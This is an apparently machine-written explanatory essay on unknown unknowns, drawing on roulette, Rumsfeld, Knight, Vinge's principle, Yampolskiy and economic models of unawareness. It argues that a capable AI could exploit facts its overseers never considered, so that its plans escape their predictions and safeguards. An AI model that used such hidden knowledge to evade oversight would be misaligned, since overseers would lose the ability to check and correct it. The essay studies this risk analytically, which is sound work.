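# Unknown unknowns and capable agents: why an agent's advantage may lie in facts its overseers do not know

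## What the agent knows and the overseer does not

An unknown unknown is a fact or possibility that someone has not thought of and so has not assigned a probability to. If one party knows such a fact and another does not, the first can make plans that the second would never think to look for. Engineers, economists and intelligence analysts have all faced this problem. It also applies to advanced AI, because the people who judge what an AI system could do may not know everything the system knows.

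A European roulette wheel has 37 pockets, numbered 0 to 36, and an American wheel has one more, marked 00. Suppose, for example, that a tourist who has only seen European wheels, and doesn't know there is any other kind, bets on single numbers at an American one. The casino pays 35 to 1 on a winning number, the normal rate for either wheel, so the tourist calculates that the house keeps an average of 1/37 of each stake, or 2.7 per cent. That would be right for a European wheel, but with 38 pockets the house keeps 2/38, or 5.3 per cent. The owner who chose the wheel has nearly doubled the margin through a fact the tourist never considered. The tourist could have discovered the extra pocket by looking at the wheel, but not by thinking harder about 37 pockets.

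The casino owner is the agent in this story because the owner chooses the plan. An agent can be a person, an organisation or an AI system. An overseer is someone who has to predict, judge or limit what the agent does. The tourist has no authority over the casino and so is only an observer. A gambling inspector would be an overseer, and one who knew no more about wheels than the tourist would certify the margin at 2.7 per cent.

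A known unknown is a question that someone knows to ask but cannot yet answer, such as where the ball will land. The tourist has never thought to ask whether a second kind of wheel exists, so its existence is an unknown unknown. The example of the two wheels comes from Faulkner, Feduzi and Runde (2016). *Unknowns, Black Swans and Keynesian Uncertainty* reserves "unknown unknown" for a gap in knowledge that a person does not know is there, and treats 00 as an unimagined answer to a question that the player has asked. The difference hardly matters for an agent seeking an advantage, because the tourist gives 00 no probability in either case, so the term covers both here.

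It matters more whether someone has never thought of a possibility or has thought of it and wrongly ruled it out. A gambler who knows both wheels but mistakes this one for European has considered 00 and dismissed it, and could correct the mistake by checking. The tourist has never thought of 00, so nothing prompts him to check. The black swan, the most famous emblem of surprise, is an example of the gambler's kind of mistake. Nassim Taleb popularized "Black Swan" as the name for an unforeseen event with an extreme impact, but Faulkner and colleagues point out that Europeans had thought of black swans. They believed them impossible until a Dutch party came across some in Western Australia in the late seventeenth century.

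An overseer can have a complete list of outcomes and still not know the facts that will decide between them. Faulkner and colleagues give the example of a European war. It either happens or it doesn't, so the list of outcomes is complete, but there may be causes of war that nobody has considered. Similarly, a prison governor may have "the prisoner escapes" on the list but not know about a forgotten drain under the laundry, and so underestimate the chance of escape. When people say that an agent did something nobody had thought of, they often mean that nobody had thought of the route, even if they had considered the outcome. The technical term for never having thought of a possibility is unawareness, and economists and logicians have built formal models of it.

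### Where the phrase comes from

Engineers talked about unknown unknowns long before politicians did. Faulkner and colleagues date the distinction to engineering circles of the 1950s, though firm citations are later. Lighter (2011), in *unknown unknowns*, a post to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, found a snippet that seemed to come from a 1950 social-work journal but could not confirm it. The earliest use Lighter could confirm is in the record of US Senate hearings on the defence budget, printed in 1969, in a passage on why the price of a new weapon is so hard to set in advance. By that year people had already shortened the term to "unk-unk".

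The weapons programmes of the period show why engineers needed a word for it. The OSD Historical Office's official history of the US Secretary of Defense's department has a chapter on "unanticipated unknowns". One of its cases is the F-102 interceptor. The manufacturer, Convair, was tooling up to build 125 aircraft a month when it became clear that drag on the new delta wing was holding the plane below the speed of sound. The redesign forced Convair to throw away 20,000 of its 30,000 tools. But surprise is sometimes blamed for problems that had other causes. Cost estimates for the Mark II, an electronic navigation and attack system for the F-111, rose from $425 million in June 1966 to $1.09 billion in January 1968. According to the same history, this was partly due to unforeseen problems, but the schedule was also far too tight, and both the contractor and the Air Force had been unrealistic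 about the cost.

The phrase "unknown unknowns" reached the general public in February 2002 through Donald Rumsfeld, then US Secretary of Defense. Rumsfeld recalls in his memoir, *Known and Unknown*, that a journalist at a Pentagon press briefing brought up reports that there was no direct link between Saddam Hussein's government and terrorists seeking weapons of mass destruction. Rumsfeld replied that there are known knowns, known unknowns and unknown unknowns, "the ones we don't know we don't know", and that the last tend to be the difficult ones. The Plain English Campaign, a British group, gave the remark its annual award for the most baffling statement by a public figure.

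Rumsfeld had picked up a version of the phrase in the late 1990s from William Graham, a former head of NASA, when the two served on a commission on the ballistic missile threat. Members of the commission worried that some intelligence briefers, when they had no information about an activity, concluded that it was not taking place. According to Rumsfeld, this mistake led the briefers to underrate other countries' missiles. But the reply at the press briefing works equally well against any report that finds nothing, whether or not there was anything to find. Anyone who argues from unknown unknowns has to say what would count against the argument, or it will support every fear equally.

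The meaning of "unknown unknowns" also shifted a little between the engineers and Rumsfeld. The drag on the F-102's delta wing surprised everybody, and although such surprises cost money, no opponent was exploiting it. Rumsfeld's chief example is the attack of 11 September 2001, in which nineteen hijackers used airliners as missiles. One can dispute whether the whole American government had failed to imagine such an attack, but the hijackers had certainly imagined it, and a surprise of this kind can be central to somebody's plan. David Barnhart made the general point in passing, in the exchange on the Lighter post, that what is unknown to one group may not be unknown to another.

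### Knight's risk and uncertainty

Unknown unknowns overlap only partly with what the American economist Frank Knight called "uncertainty", though people often treat them as a new name for it. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), Knight wanted to explain why firms earn profits even where competition ought to remove them, and his explanation depended on how people arrive at a probability.

Knight used "risk" for chances that people can measure, either by calculation, as with a fair die, or by counting similar cases. No one can say whether a particular building will burn down, but an insurer with thousands of buildings on its books can say roughly how many will. Champagne makers know that a fairly constant share of their bottles will burst, so they treat the loss as a cost and pass it on to the customer. Knight used "uncertainty" for cases where neither method works, such as a manufacturer's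 decision about whether to enlarge a factory. That decision is so particular to the firm and the moment that there are no similar cases to count, and the manufacturer has to rely on judgement. Knight argued that profit is the reward for bearing this uncertainty, since nobody can insure against a bad judgement of this kind.

Knight's manufacturer, though, knows that the question is whether the extension will pay, even if the answer can't be measured. Knight observes that people in this position make an estimate and then judge how far to trust it. The tourist at the roulette table does neither for 00, because the tourist doesn't know there is a question to ask about it.

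John Maynard Keynes's best-known remarks on uncertainty, from 1937, mostly concern situations like the manufacturer's. Keynes said roulette involves no real uncertainty, and contrasted it with the prospect of a European war and the price of copper twenty years later, about which "we simply do not know". Faulkner and colleagues find little room for unimagined possibilities in most of his examples, since a war either happens or doesn't, and the price of copper will be some number. They make an exception for the weather, and a clearer one for the position of private wealth-holders in 1970, a question so open and so far in the future that important possibilities could easily have occurred to no one.

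Knight comes near the idea once, in passing. After listing five ways in which people differ in facing the future, Knight adds "for completeness" a sixth factor, occurrences "so revolutionary and unexpected by any one" that it would hardly be fair to call them errors of judgement. Townsend et al. (2024) read Knight differently, taking true uncertainty to be about what is possible at all, which would bring it much closer to unawareness. The factory example seems to fit the usual reading better, since every manufacturer knows that a larger factory might be unprofitable.

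*How is non-knowledge represented in economic theory?* (2012) avoids this confusion by distinguishing risk, ambiguity, where people know the possibilities but not their probabilities, and unawareness, where people do not know all the possibilities. Policy writers do not always make these distinctions carefully. *On Known Unknowns and Unknowns Unknowns*, an article on the blog Econbrowser, describes a 2018 World Bank framework in which a known unknown is a risk with a known distribution, and an unknown unknown is a risk whose distribution people have no prior idea of, or do not even know exists. Under that definition, Knight's factory extension could count as an unknown unknown, even though the manufacturer may have been considering it for months.

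### The argument in five steps

With these terms in place, the argument about capable agents is short. The first four steps are premises and the fifth is the conclusion.

1. The domain holds useful facts that the overseers neither know nor suspect.
2. The agent can come to know them.
3. Acting on them gives a substantial advantage.
4. The overseers would not recognise the resulting plan in time.
5. So an assessment that lists foreseeable strategies understates what the agent can do.

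All of this concerns what an AI system can do. Whether a system that knew useful facts its overseers had never considered would want to do harm is a separate question, which calls for different evidence. It might use those facts to help, or never use them, just as a locksmith who can open doors that the householder believes are secure may not be a thief. Ability still matters by itself, because an overseer who relies on a safeguard is relying on the system being unable to get around it.

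The argument also does not require the agent to be smarter overall. The casino owner may be worse at arithmetic than the tourist. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, allows for an AI that is less competent overall than a human but still unpredictable, because it searches among options that people find hard to survey. The entry uses the term "strong uncontainability" for an agent whose winning plans an observer would not recognise as good even after seeing them.

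Any of the premises can be false even if the others are true. Premise 1 is false when the overseers' list is complete. For example, once everybody has inspected the wheel, they know all 38 numbers that can come up. Faulkner and colleagues regard games of chance as a special case because these are simple, closed systems. They expect people's lists to be incomplete much more often in practical affairs. This makes premise 1 plausible in general but does not establish it for any particular domain.

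Premise 2 fails when the fact is out of the agent's reach too. Black holes, Barnhart's example of a former unknown unknown, gave nobody an advantage before anyone had thought of them. They also show how premise 3 can fail, since astronomers now know a good deal about them without having gained any obvious advantage over other people. A fact also gives an agent little advantage if the agent could do the same thing without it, as when a burglar knows of a secret tunnel into a house whose front door is unlocked.

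The roulette table shows how premise 4 can fail. The tourist doesn't know about the 00 until the ball lands on it, and the odds are about even that this happens within 26 spins. After that many spins, a tourist betting one chip a spin has lost, on average, about two-thirds of a chip more than they expected. The casino reveals its secret by using it, at little extra loss to the tourist. If the tourist had bet everything on the first spin, the discovery would have come too late to help. So it matters a great deal whether an agent must use its hidden fact many times, in view of the overseers, or only once.

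The premises must also all be true of the same fact. A domain might contain one unsuspected fact that the agent can discover but that is worthless, and another that is very valuable but would take a decade of experiments to discover. Each premise would then be true of some fact, but the conclusion would not follow. A single fact that meets all four conditions is enough, though, and a domain with very many unexamined parts gives an agent many chances to find one.

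Even where the conclusion does follow, it doesn't give the size of the error. It applies to an assessment that stops at the listed strategies. An assessor can try to do better by adding an allowance for whatever the list has missed, but it is hard to choose how large that allowance should be. The gambling inspector's figure was too low by 2.6 percentage points, but calculating that error requires knowing both wheels, and the inspector knows only one.

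## Plans that cannot be predicted and plans that cannot be recognised

The tourist at the American roulette wheel lost money because they didn't know a fact. A beginner who loses at chess to a world champion knows the same rules and sees the same pieces, but the champion can work out more from them. The two cases need different remedies, though they are easy to confuse because neither the tourist nor the beginner can foresee the other side's plan. More time or a faster computer would help an overseer who only lacks thinking power, but an overseer who lacks a fact has to discover it or hear it from someone.

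### Unpredictable moves, predictable results

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, described the gap in thinking power in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008). Suppose Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, plays a lesser grandmaster. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell the two apart by their moves. If asked to predict either man's next move, he would name the best one he could find, so his prediction would be the same for both. He still believes that Kasparov is the better player, so he expects Kasparov to win.

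Yudkowsky's other example is a friend driving him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict which way the car will turn at each junction, but he is confident that they will arrive. If the friend's house were on the other side of the city, he would still predict this, even though every turn would be different. Yudkowsky only has to know that the friend wants to reach the airport, plans well enough to get there and knows the roads.

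Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* names this state of mind, in which an observer becomes less sure of a capable agent's moves and more sure of where they will lead. The name comes from the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who tried to write a story about a human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell wrote in his rejection letter, "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Arbital's *Vinge's Law* generalises this to the rule that fictional characters can't be much smarter than their authors.

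Vinge's principle, the version for real agents, is that a less intelligent agent can't predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one in a domain too complicated for perfect play. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* argues for this using Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov in a 1997 chess match. Anyone who always knew where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. So when its programmers built a machine that played better than they did, they gave up the ability to foresee its exact moves, though they still knew it would try to win.

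A made-up example shows how much easier it can be to predict that an agent will win than to predict its moves. Suppose a casual player faces Deep Blue and, before each of its moves, assigns a probability to each of 20 legal options. The player gives 40 per cent to the move that looks most likely, 55 per cent to the next four combined, and 5 per cent to the other fifteen combined, which look bad. If those numbers are about right, the chance of correctly naming all of Deep Blue's moves in a 40-move game is 0.4 to the power of 40, or about one in eight million billion. The same player could sensibly be 99 per cent confident that Deep Blue will win.

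Arbital contrasts Deep Blue with an opponent it calls RandomBlue, which picks each move at random using the probabilities the player has just assigned to Deep Blue's moves. On every turn, the player's forecast is the same for both opponents. But over 40 turns RandomBlue has an 87 per cent chance of playing at least one of the fifteen bad-looking moves, and it follows up its good moves only by luck, so the player would expect to beat it.

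The player should also react to a surprising move in opposite ways depending on the opponent. If RandomBlue gives away its queen, the move is probably a randomly chosen blunder, and the player should take the queen. If Deep Blue does it, the player should suspect a trap. Deep Blue chose the move after comparing it with all the others, so it is probably better than it looks.

Forecasts of single moves leave out how Deep Blue's moves fit together. One reader of Yudkowsky's post contrasted this with pinball. Anyone who knows the odds at each bumper can work out that the ball will end up in the hole, without supposing that it is aiming for anything. To predict how Kasparov's game will end, a forecaster has to know both the odds on each move and that he is trying to win.

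A reasoner with unlimited computing power wouldn't need this separate belief about the result, because it could calculate Deep Blue's exact moves. The standard theory of rational belief assumes such a "logically omniscient" reasoner, who sees at once everything that follows from what it knows. According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), this makes the theory a poor tool for studying how an agent could reason about another whose outputs it can't predict. A reader of the entry on Vinge's principle asked whether one could predict Deep Blue's every move by working through its program by hand. In principle one could, though it would take an absurdly long time. The entry limits its claim to prediction without a machine's help.

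### Knowing what the agent wants

The 99 per cent figure depends on knowing that Deep Blue is trying to win. Suppose its operators have secretly set it to lose, to get better odds on a rematch. A player who knows exactly how strong the machine is, but doesn't know about the change, will confidently make the wrong prediction. The airport passenger could make the same mistake, since a kidnapper might take the same first few turns as a friend.

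Another reader objected that there was nothing strange about Yudkowsky's examples, because a thermostat allows the same kind of prediction. With the dial at 20°C, nobody can say exactly when the heating will come on, since that depends on the weather and on how many people are in the room, but the temperature will stay near 20. The objection is correct, so an agent needn't be very intelligent for its results to be easier to predict than its actions. The example also shows that predicting the result requires knowing the goal, because someone who can't see the dial can't say how warm the room will be.

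An agent may be unable to predict another agent whose goals it doesn't know, even when the two are equally capable. In *On the impossibility of predicting the behavior of rational agents*, Foster and Young (2001) proved that in some games where players are unsure of one another's payoffs, perfectly rational players can't learn to predict their opponents even approximately, whatever learning method they use. This happens because of a feedback loop in which each player's decisions change how the opponent behaves, as Brcic and Yampolskiy explain in *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021). They add that stricter assumptions about the game can make prediction possible again.

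An observer who doesn't know the final goal may still be able to work out some of the steps towards it. In an example from Arbital, people find a giant alien machine with superconducting cables. They could guess that the cables carry electrical power efficiently and that somebody very capable designed them, without knowing what the power is for.

Knowing an agent's goal and that it is highly skilled doesn't let us predict the outcome when skill has little effect on it. AI Impacts, a research group, points out that in chaotic systems a small uncertainty at the start can make some predictions impossible for any intelligence. If an agent bets on the exact weather a month ahead, we shouldn't be 99 per cent confident that it will win, however much it wants to.

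### The drawing of an air conditioner

Strong uncontainability, the idea behind the fourth premise, concerns facts the observer does not know. Arbital illustrates it with people in the 11th century who want to cool a house. They would understand how running cold river water over surfaces in the house could cool it, but they would not recognise an air conditioner as a solution if someone showed them a drawing of one.

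An air conditioner works by moving heat. A compressor squeezes a gas, which makes it hot. The hot gas flows through a coil outdoors, gives up heat to the outside air and turns to liquid. The liquid then passes through a narrow valve into a low-pressure coil indoors, where it evaporates, becomes very cold and takes up heat from the room before returning to the compressor.

A medieval observer could follow every line in a drawing of an air conditioner and still see only a closed loop of pipe with a pump on it. The observer doesn't know how pressure affects temperature, or that electricity can turn a motor to drive the pump. The first gap is more serious. Someone who had never heard of electric motors could imagine a mule or a water wheel driving the pump, but without knowing how pressure affects temperature, they would have no reason to think the machine would cool anything. A brilliant observer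 might discover the relationship by experimenting with bellows, but would first need some reason to connect bellows with cooling a house.

How much trouble such a plan causes an overseer depends on what it would take to convince them that it works. The river water is the easy case because the householder, who may not have thought of it, recognises it on sight. An overseer who reads plans before approving them would catch a plan of this kind. The air conditioner also needs an explanation the householder can trust, and someone who knows nothing about gases can't easily tell a true explanation from a false one that sounds just as good.

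There may also be plans that no explanation could make humans understand. The Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2025) gives the example of a chimpanzee that feels safe from humans up a tree because it could never predict arrows, ladders, chainsaws or helicopters. The example is a reply to people who say that some feats imagined for a superintelligence are physically impossible. It shows that a feeling of impossibility can mislead, but not that any particular feat is possible. It also mixes the two gaps, since the chimpanzee lacks both the facts and the capacity to learn them. Whether any agent could surpass humans by as much is an open question. Unlike chimpanzees, people can follow a very long calculation one step at a time on paper, though they can check every step without understanding why it works. The five-step argument doesn't need plans of this kind, because if nobody tells the overseer the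 missing fact, it makes no difference whether the overseer could have understood it.

A demonstration can take the place of an explanation. After an hour in a room with a working air conditioner, the householder would believe that it works without knowing anything about gases. This is why, in Arbital's example, nobody runs the machine. Overseers can often insist on a trial, but a trial won't protect them from a plan that does its damage the first time anyone carries it out.

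### Tic-tac-toe and rich domains

Neither gap matters in tic-tac-toe. Most adults who have played a few games can always force a draw, so a superintelligence could not beat them. The game has no better strategy left to find and no hidden facts.

Writers on AI safety call a domain "rich" when it differs from tic-tac-toe in this respect. The entry *rich domain* on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, sets two conditions, both relative to the observer's intelligence. The space of strategies must be too large and irregular for the observer to search for all the best ones, and the observer's knowledge of how the domain works must not make it easy to rule out particular events or achievements absolutely. AISafety.info's *What is Vinge's principle?* uses nearly the same conditions but requires only one of them.

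Chess has too many strategies for anyone to search them all, but its rules set absolute limits, such as a maximum of nine queens a side. Chess on the board is therefore rich by AISafety.info's definition and arguably not by the other. An agent that thinks better benefits from the size of the search space, while an agent that knows more benefits from the lack of firm limits, because facts the observer doesn't know can then open up routes the observer hasn't considered. A domain that is too large to search but has firm limits can produce moves that nobody predicts, but it gives little reason to expect plans that observers couldn't recognise as solutions even if they saw them.

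As a practical test, AISafety.info also suggests that a domain must be rich if people are still discovering better strategies in it. If the discoveries stop, the test is inconclusive, because there may be nothing left to find or people may have stopped looking.

The Alignment Forum entry ranks tic-tac-toe in the real world as richer than chess or go considered as pure logic, because a real game involves more than its rules. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* lists ways of winning a real chess game that no chess book covers. A player could bribe the opponent with candy, switch pieces while nobody is looking, or sabotage the cameras so that the opponent seems to have cheated. Most of these would not surprise an experienced tournament director, so they are poor examples of unknown facts, but they do show that a complete list of legal moves doesn't cover everything that can happen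 during a real game.

The entry bases its claim about almost all real domains on the entanglement of things in the world, but it also gives an example of entanglement that seems useless to any agent: a pebble thrown on Earth has some gravitational influence on the Moon. For a domain to be rich in a way that matters, an agent has to be able to use the connections. A novice can be unable to predict a chess program's moves and still know that it won't knock the board over, because the program has no physical means of doing so.

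### How much a proof of unpredictability rules out

In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy tries to turn Vinge's principle into a theorem. He argues that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions of a smarter-than-human system, even knowing its final goals. His proof is by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and so would be as smart as the superintelligence. This contradicts the definition of a superintelligence as smarter than any person.

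The weak step in Yampolskiy's proof is the inference that anyone who can predict a superintelligence's decisions must be as smart as it is. Anyone can predict that a superintelligence playing tic-tac-toe to win or draw will block an opponent who has two in a row. So the proof shows at most that a less intelligent person cannot predict every decision the system makes. A person could also run a copy of the system and read its answers, which doesn't take great intelligence either. In a later survey, Yampolskiy and Mario Brcic list the proof as not rigorous and question its definition of "superhuman".

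If the argument is repaired along these lines, it still implies that overseers can't foresee, unaided, every step a much more capable system will take in a complicated domain, so they can't approve each step in advance, as they might want to. But it leaves room for partial prediction. Yampolskiy accepts that statistical prediction can do better than chance, and Brcic and Yampolskiy ask how much predictability, short of perfection, would be enough.

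Yampolskiy also cites Rice's theorem, a result in computer science which implies that no single method can decide, for every program, whether it will ever produce a given output. The theorem doesn't rule out settling the question for a particular program. Yampolskiy also cites the physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld, who found that some processes whose details can only be learned by running them are still predictable on a large scale.

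Researchers who study current AI systems mostly aim for this kind of partial prediction. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) recommends forecasting measurable results, such as performance and safety, rather than everything a system will do. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely each query in a set was to produce a particular bad behaviour, such as help with dangerous chemical synthesis. The highest of these probabilities rose predictably as the number of queries grew, so they could forecast failures at up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested. Developers can also test a system before release under conditions meant to resemble its real use, as in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026).

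These methods help more with the gap in thinking power than with the gap in facts. To make a forecast like that of Jones and colleagues, someone first has to name the behaviour to look for. Similarly, if overseers build a simulated world themselves, they can only put in what they know. If medieval engineers simulated a house and left out the effect of pressure on temperature, the air conditioner would do nothing in their simulation, and they would conclude that it was useless. A trial in a real house would include the physics whether or not the engineers knew about it, but trying out a dangerous plan in the real world can do harm.

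### What the 10th century can prove about the 21st

Yampolskiy quotes a historical argument that useful unknown facts still exist, which neither the air conditioner example nor his own proof shows. The argument is that the 10th century could not have contained the 20th, although people in both had the same kind of brain, and that it would be odd if the present generation were the first to have found the true laws of the universe.

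The comparison is better than the one with the chimpanzee because it holds biology roughly constant. The 20th century's advantage came from accumulated knowledge and the tools and industries built on it. Every earlier generation also lacked facts that later proved useful, so the present one probably does too. This supports the first premise, at least for some domains.

People understand some subjects much better than others. A modern chemist has very strong reasons to think that no agent, however intelligent, could turn lead into gold by an ordinary chemical reaction, whereas a 10th-century alchemist had no good reason to rule out doing it in a crucible. Human psychology, which a source quoted by Yampolskiy names as a likely place for surprises, is much less well understood than chemistry. The choice of problem also affects how wide the gap between the 10th and 20th centuries looks. The best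 way to cool a house changed completely, but a 10th-century commander would have had no trouble understanding a 20th-century plan to starve a garrison into surrender.

The larger difficulty with comparing the 10th and 20th centuries is that they are a thousand years apart, while an AI system and its overseers exist at the same time and can read many of the same books. People in the 20th century knew more physics because many generations before them had done experiments. An agent that knows important facts its overseers don't must also have a source for them. Better evidence would come from cases where one person understood something that a contemporary had never considered, since neither would have had a thousand years' head start.

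## Modelling a person who has not conceived of a possibility

When one person understands something that another has never considered, they reason from different lists of possibilities. Ordinary probability theory describes someone who has a single list and assumes it is complete.

The technical name for the list is a state space. For the tourist at the roulette table it has 37 entries, one for each pocket the tourist knows about, and each has a probability of 1/37. These add up to 1, which leaves nothing for 00. As the economist Burkhard Schipper (2025) points out in *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism*, people give no probability, "not even zero", to something they are unaware of. The tourist has no opinion about a bet against 00, whereas a gambler who gave 00 a probability of zero would be certain that it won't come up and would be willing to bet a house against it.

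Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising probabilities in light of evidence, doesn't fill the gap. It removes the possibilities that the evidence excludes and scales up the probabilities of the rest. Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, observe that this can only shrink the list of possibilities. A ball landing on 00 excludes every possibility on the tourist's list and leaves none to scale up.

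### The theorem of 1998

Economists at first hoped to model unawareness by keeping the single list and dropping one assumption of the standard model, that anyone who doesn't know something knows that they don't know it. *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) gives a counterexample to this assumption. The economist Oliver Hart was planning a house and did not foresee that city regulations might forbid the driveway where he wanted it. He didn't know about the rule, but it would be absurd to say he knew that he didn't know about it.

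Dekel and colleagues use a story about Sherlock Holmes to show what goes wrong. A burglar would have made the dog bark, and a stray dog would have made the cat howl. On a quiet night, Holmes concludes that nobody came. Watson misses the point of the silence and still thinks that there may have been a burglar, a stray dog or no intruder. He doesn't know that there was a burglar, and he doesn't know that he doesn't know, because he can't rule out the state in which a burglar came and he knows it. So Watson looks unaware of the burglar. But the quiet night is the only one of the three states in which he is unaware of the burglar, so in the model "Watson is unaware of the burglar" and "nobody came" are the same event. Since Watson is aware that perhaps nobody came, he must also be aware of being unaware of the burglar, which makes no sense.

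The theorem shows that the trouble is general. It rests on four assumptions:

1. Someone who is unaware of a possibility doesn't know that it holds, and doesn't know that they don't know it. ("Plausibility")
2. Nobody ever knows, of a particular possibility, that they are unaware of it. ("KU introspection")
3. Someone who is unaware of a possibility is also unaware of being unaware of it. ("AU introspection")
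4. Everybody knows whatever is true in every state on the list. ("Necessitation")

The first assumption depends on what "unaware" means. Dekel and colleagues say that a doctor fifty years earlier was unaware of AIDS because such a disease had not occurred to her. If someone had asked her what AIDS was, she would have known that she didn't know.

Suppose that in some state the tourist is unaware of 00, and let S be the statement "the tourist doesn't know that they are unaware of 00". By assumption 3, the tourist is also unaware of this unawareness, so by assumption 1 they don't know S. But by assumption 2, S is true in every state, and by assumption 4, the tourist knows everything that is true in every state, so they do know S. This is a contradiction, so there is no state in which the tourist is unaware of 00.

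The proof takes one line in symbols. Let Ω be the whole list, K(E) the states in which the person knows E, U(E) the states in which the person is unaware of E, and ¬ "not". Then

U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)) ⊆ ¬K(¬K(U(E))) = ¬K(Ω) = ∅

The steps use assumptions 3, 1, 2 and 4 in that order, and ∅ means that there are no such states.

Replacing Assumption 4 with something milder helps very little, even though it seems the weakest assumption because nobody knows every truth. Requiring only that people know whatever follows from what they know implies that anyone who is unaware of one thing knows nothing. Requiring only that they know trivial truths, such as "if it rains, it rains", about the things they are aware of implies that anyone who is unaware of one thing is unaware of everything.

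Dekel and colleagues trace the result to two features of the standard model. Every statement is either true or false in each state, and statements that are true in exactly the same states count as the same statement. "The ball lands on red or it doesn't" is true in every state, and so is "the tourist doesn't know that they are unaware of 00". A tourist who knows the first therefore automatically knows the second. Dekel and colleagues suggest letting some statements be neither true nor false in the states that a person imagines. For example, "the ball can land on 00" would be neither true nor false in the states the tourist imagines.

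### A reply to the theorem

Fritz and Lederman (2015), in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness*, accept the 1998 paper's proof but argue that it doesn't support that paper's title. They call a state "real" if it represents a situation the modeller wants to describe, and "subjective" if it is included to record what somebody considers possible. Many states are both, but some are only subjective. For example, an economist modelling rational traders who think each other irrational has to include states with irrational traders, even though the theory is not about such people.

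The assumptions about unawareness are plausible for real states, but the 1998 proof requires them to hold in every state. Fritz and Lederman argue that this requirement is too strong. By assumptions 1 and 3, the tourist doesn't know that they don't know about their own unawareness. These models usually represent someone's not knowing a thing by including a state in which the thing is false. Here, that means a state in which the tourist does know that they are unaware of 00, which breaks assumption 2. No real tourist is ever in that state, but the model has to include it. They then give a model with three states, only one of them real, in which all four assumptions hold at the real state and the person there is still unaware of something.

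They also prove their own impossibility result, whose assumptions need to hold only at a real state. Suppose that anyone aware of "A and B" is aware of A and of B, and that anyone aware of "not A" is aware of A. In a standard model, "there is a sheep and there is no sheep" is the same event as "there is a black hole and there is no black hole", because neither is true in any state. So anyone aware of the contradiction about the sheep must also be aware of black holes, and by the same reasoning of everything else.

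Fritz and Lederman avoid the problem by rejecting the assumption about "and" for two of three senses of "aware". A person may be unaware of something because they haven't attended to it, like the inspector in the Holmes story who hadn't considered that the dog did nothing in the night but understood as soon as Holmes mentioned it. They may also lack the concepts to think of it, or be unable to process it, as with a very long formula made of familiar words. Fritz and Lederman leave open whether standard models can handle this last kind of unawareness.

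The tourist, like the inspector, lacks a fact, which one remark about 00 would supply. The medieval householder looking at a drawing of an air conditioner lacks a concept and would need a lesson in physics. The casual player facing Deep Blue has the facts but lacks the thinking power to process the position.

On either view of the theorem, the modeller has to separate the states that could occur from the states that the person being modelled has thought of. That is easy for an economist who knows about 00 and is describing a tourist who doesn't. The model doesn't help the tourist, who would have to become aware of 00 to write it down.

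### A separate list for each person

*Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2006) proposed the best-known repair, which gives people different lists of possibilities and connects the lists. Schipper's *Unawareness* (2014) explains it with the sale of a firm whose shares are worth $100 each. A possible lawsuit would take $20 off the value of a share, and a possible innovation would add $20. The owner has thought only of the lawsuit, and the buyer only of the innovation. Neither knows whether the event they have thought of will happen, but each knows that the other hasn't thought of it.

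The model needs four lists:

| Questions on the list | States | Who reasons with it |
|---|---|---|
| Lawsuit and innovation | Both, lawsuit only, innovation only, neither | The economist describing the case |
| Lawsuit | Lawsuit, no lawsuit | The owner |
| Innovation | Innovation, no innovation | The buyer |
| None | One state with no detail | Each party, as the other imagines them |

Mathematicians call this arrangement a lattice, with the richest list at the top and the poorest at the bottom. Each state on a richer list corresponds to one state on each poorer list below it. For example, "lawsuit only" becomes "lawsuit" on the owner's list and "no innovation" on the buyer's. When the true state is "lawsuit only", the economist finds the owner's beliefs by moving down to the owner's list, where the owner considers both states possible. The economist finds what the owner thinks the buyer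 believes by moving down again, to the list with no questions on it.

This avoids the 1998 contradiction because the innovation can't be expressed in the terms of the owner's list. The owner knows everything that is true throughout that list, but this doesn't include "I don't know that I am unaware of the innovation".

In 1988, the computer scientists Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern had instead kept one list of states and attached to each state the statements that a person has in mind there. Schipper objects that this credits people with "implicit" knowledge they can't use, as if Newton had known the theory of relativity without being aware of it. An overseer's decisions can depend only on what the overseer has in mind, so the lattice fits this problem better.

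### When a new possibility appears

A lattice describes people whose lists of possibilities differ, but not how they should change their probabilities when a list grows. Karni and Vierø proposed a rule called reverse Bayesianism, under which a person who adds a new possibility lowers the probability of each old one by the same fraction, so the old possibilities keep their relative probabilities.

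One of their examples is Columbus, who presumably considered reaching India, turning back and sinking, but couldn't have considered finding a new continent. Suppose he had put the chances of the first three at 50, 30 and 20 per cent. If he now gives the continent 20 per cent, the old figures shrink in proportion to 40, 24 and 16. If he gives it 60 per cent, they shrink to 20, 12 and 8. In either case, India is still two and a half times as likely as sinking. The rule is called "reverse" because Bayes' rule would undo the change if Columbus later ruled out the continent, returning the figures to 50, 30 and 20.

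Sometimes a discovery splits the old possibilities rather than adding a new one. Suppose someone gives rain a probability of 2/3 and dry weather 1/3, and then thinks of wind for the first time. Using figures from Schipper's 2025 paper, one permitted revision gives 3/6 to rain with wind and 1/6 to each of the other three combinations. Rain still has 4/6 in total, twice the probability of dry weather.

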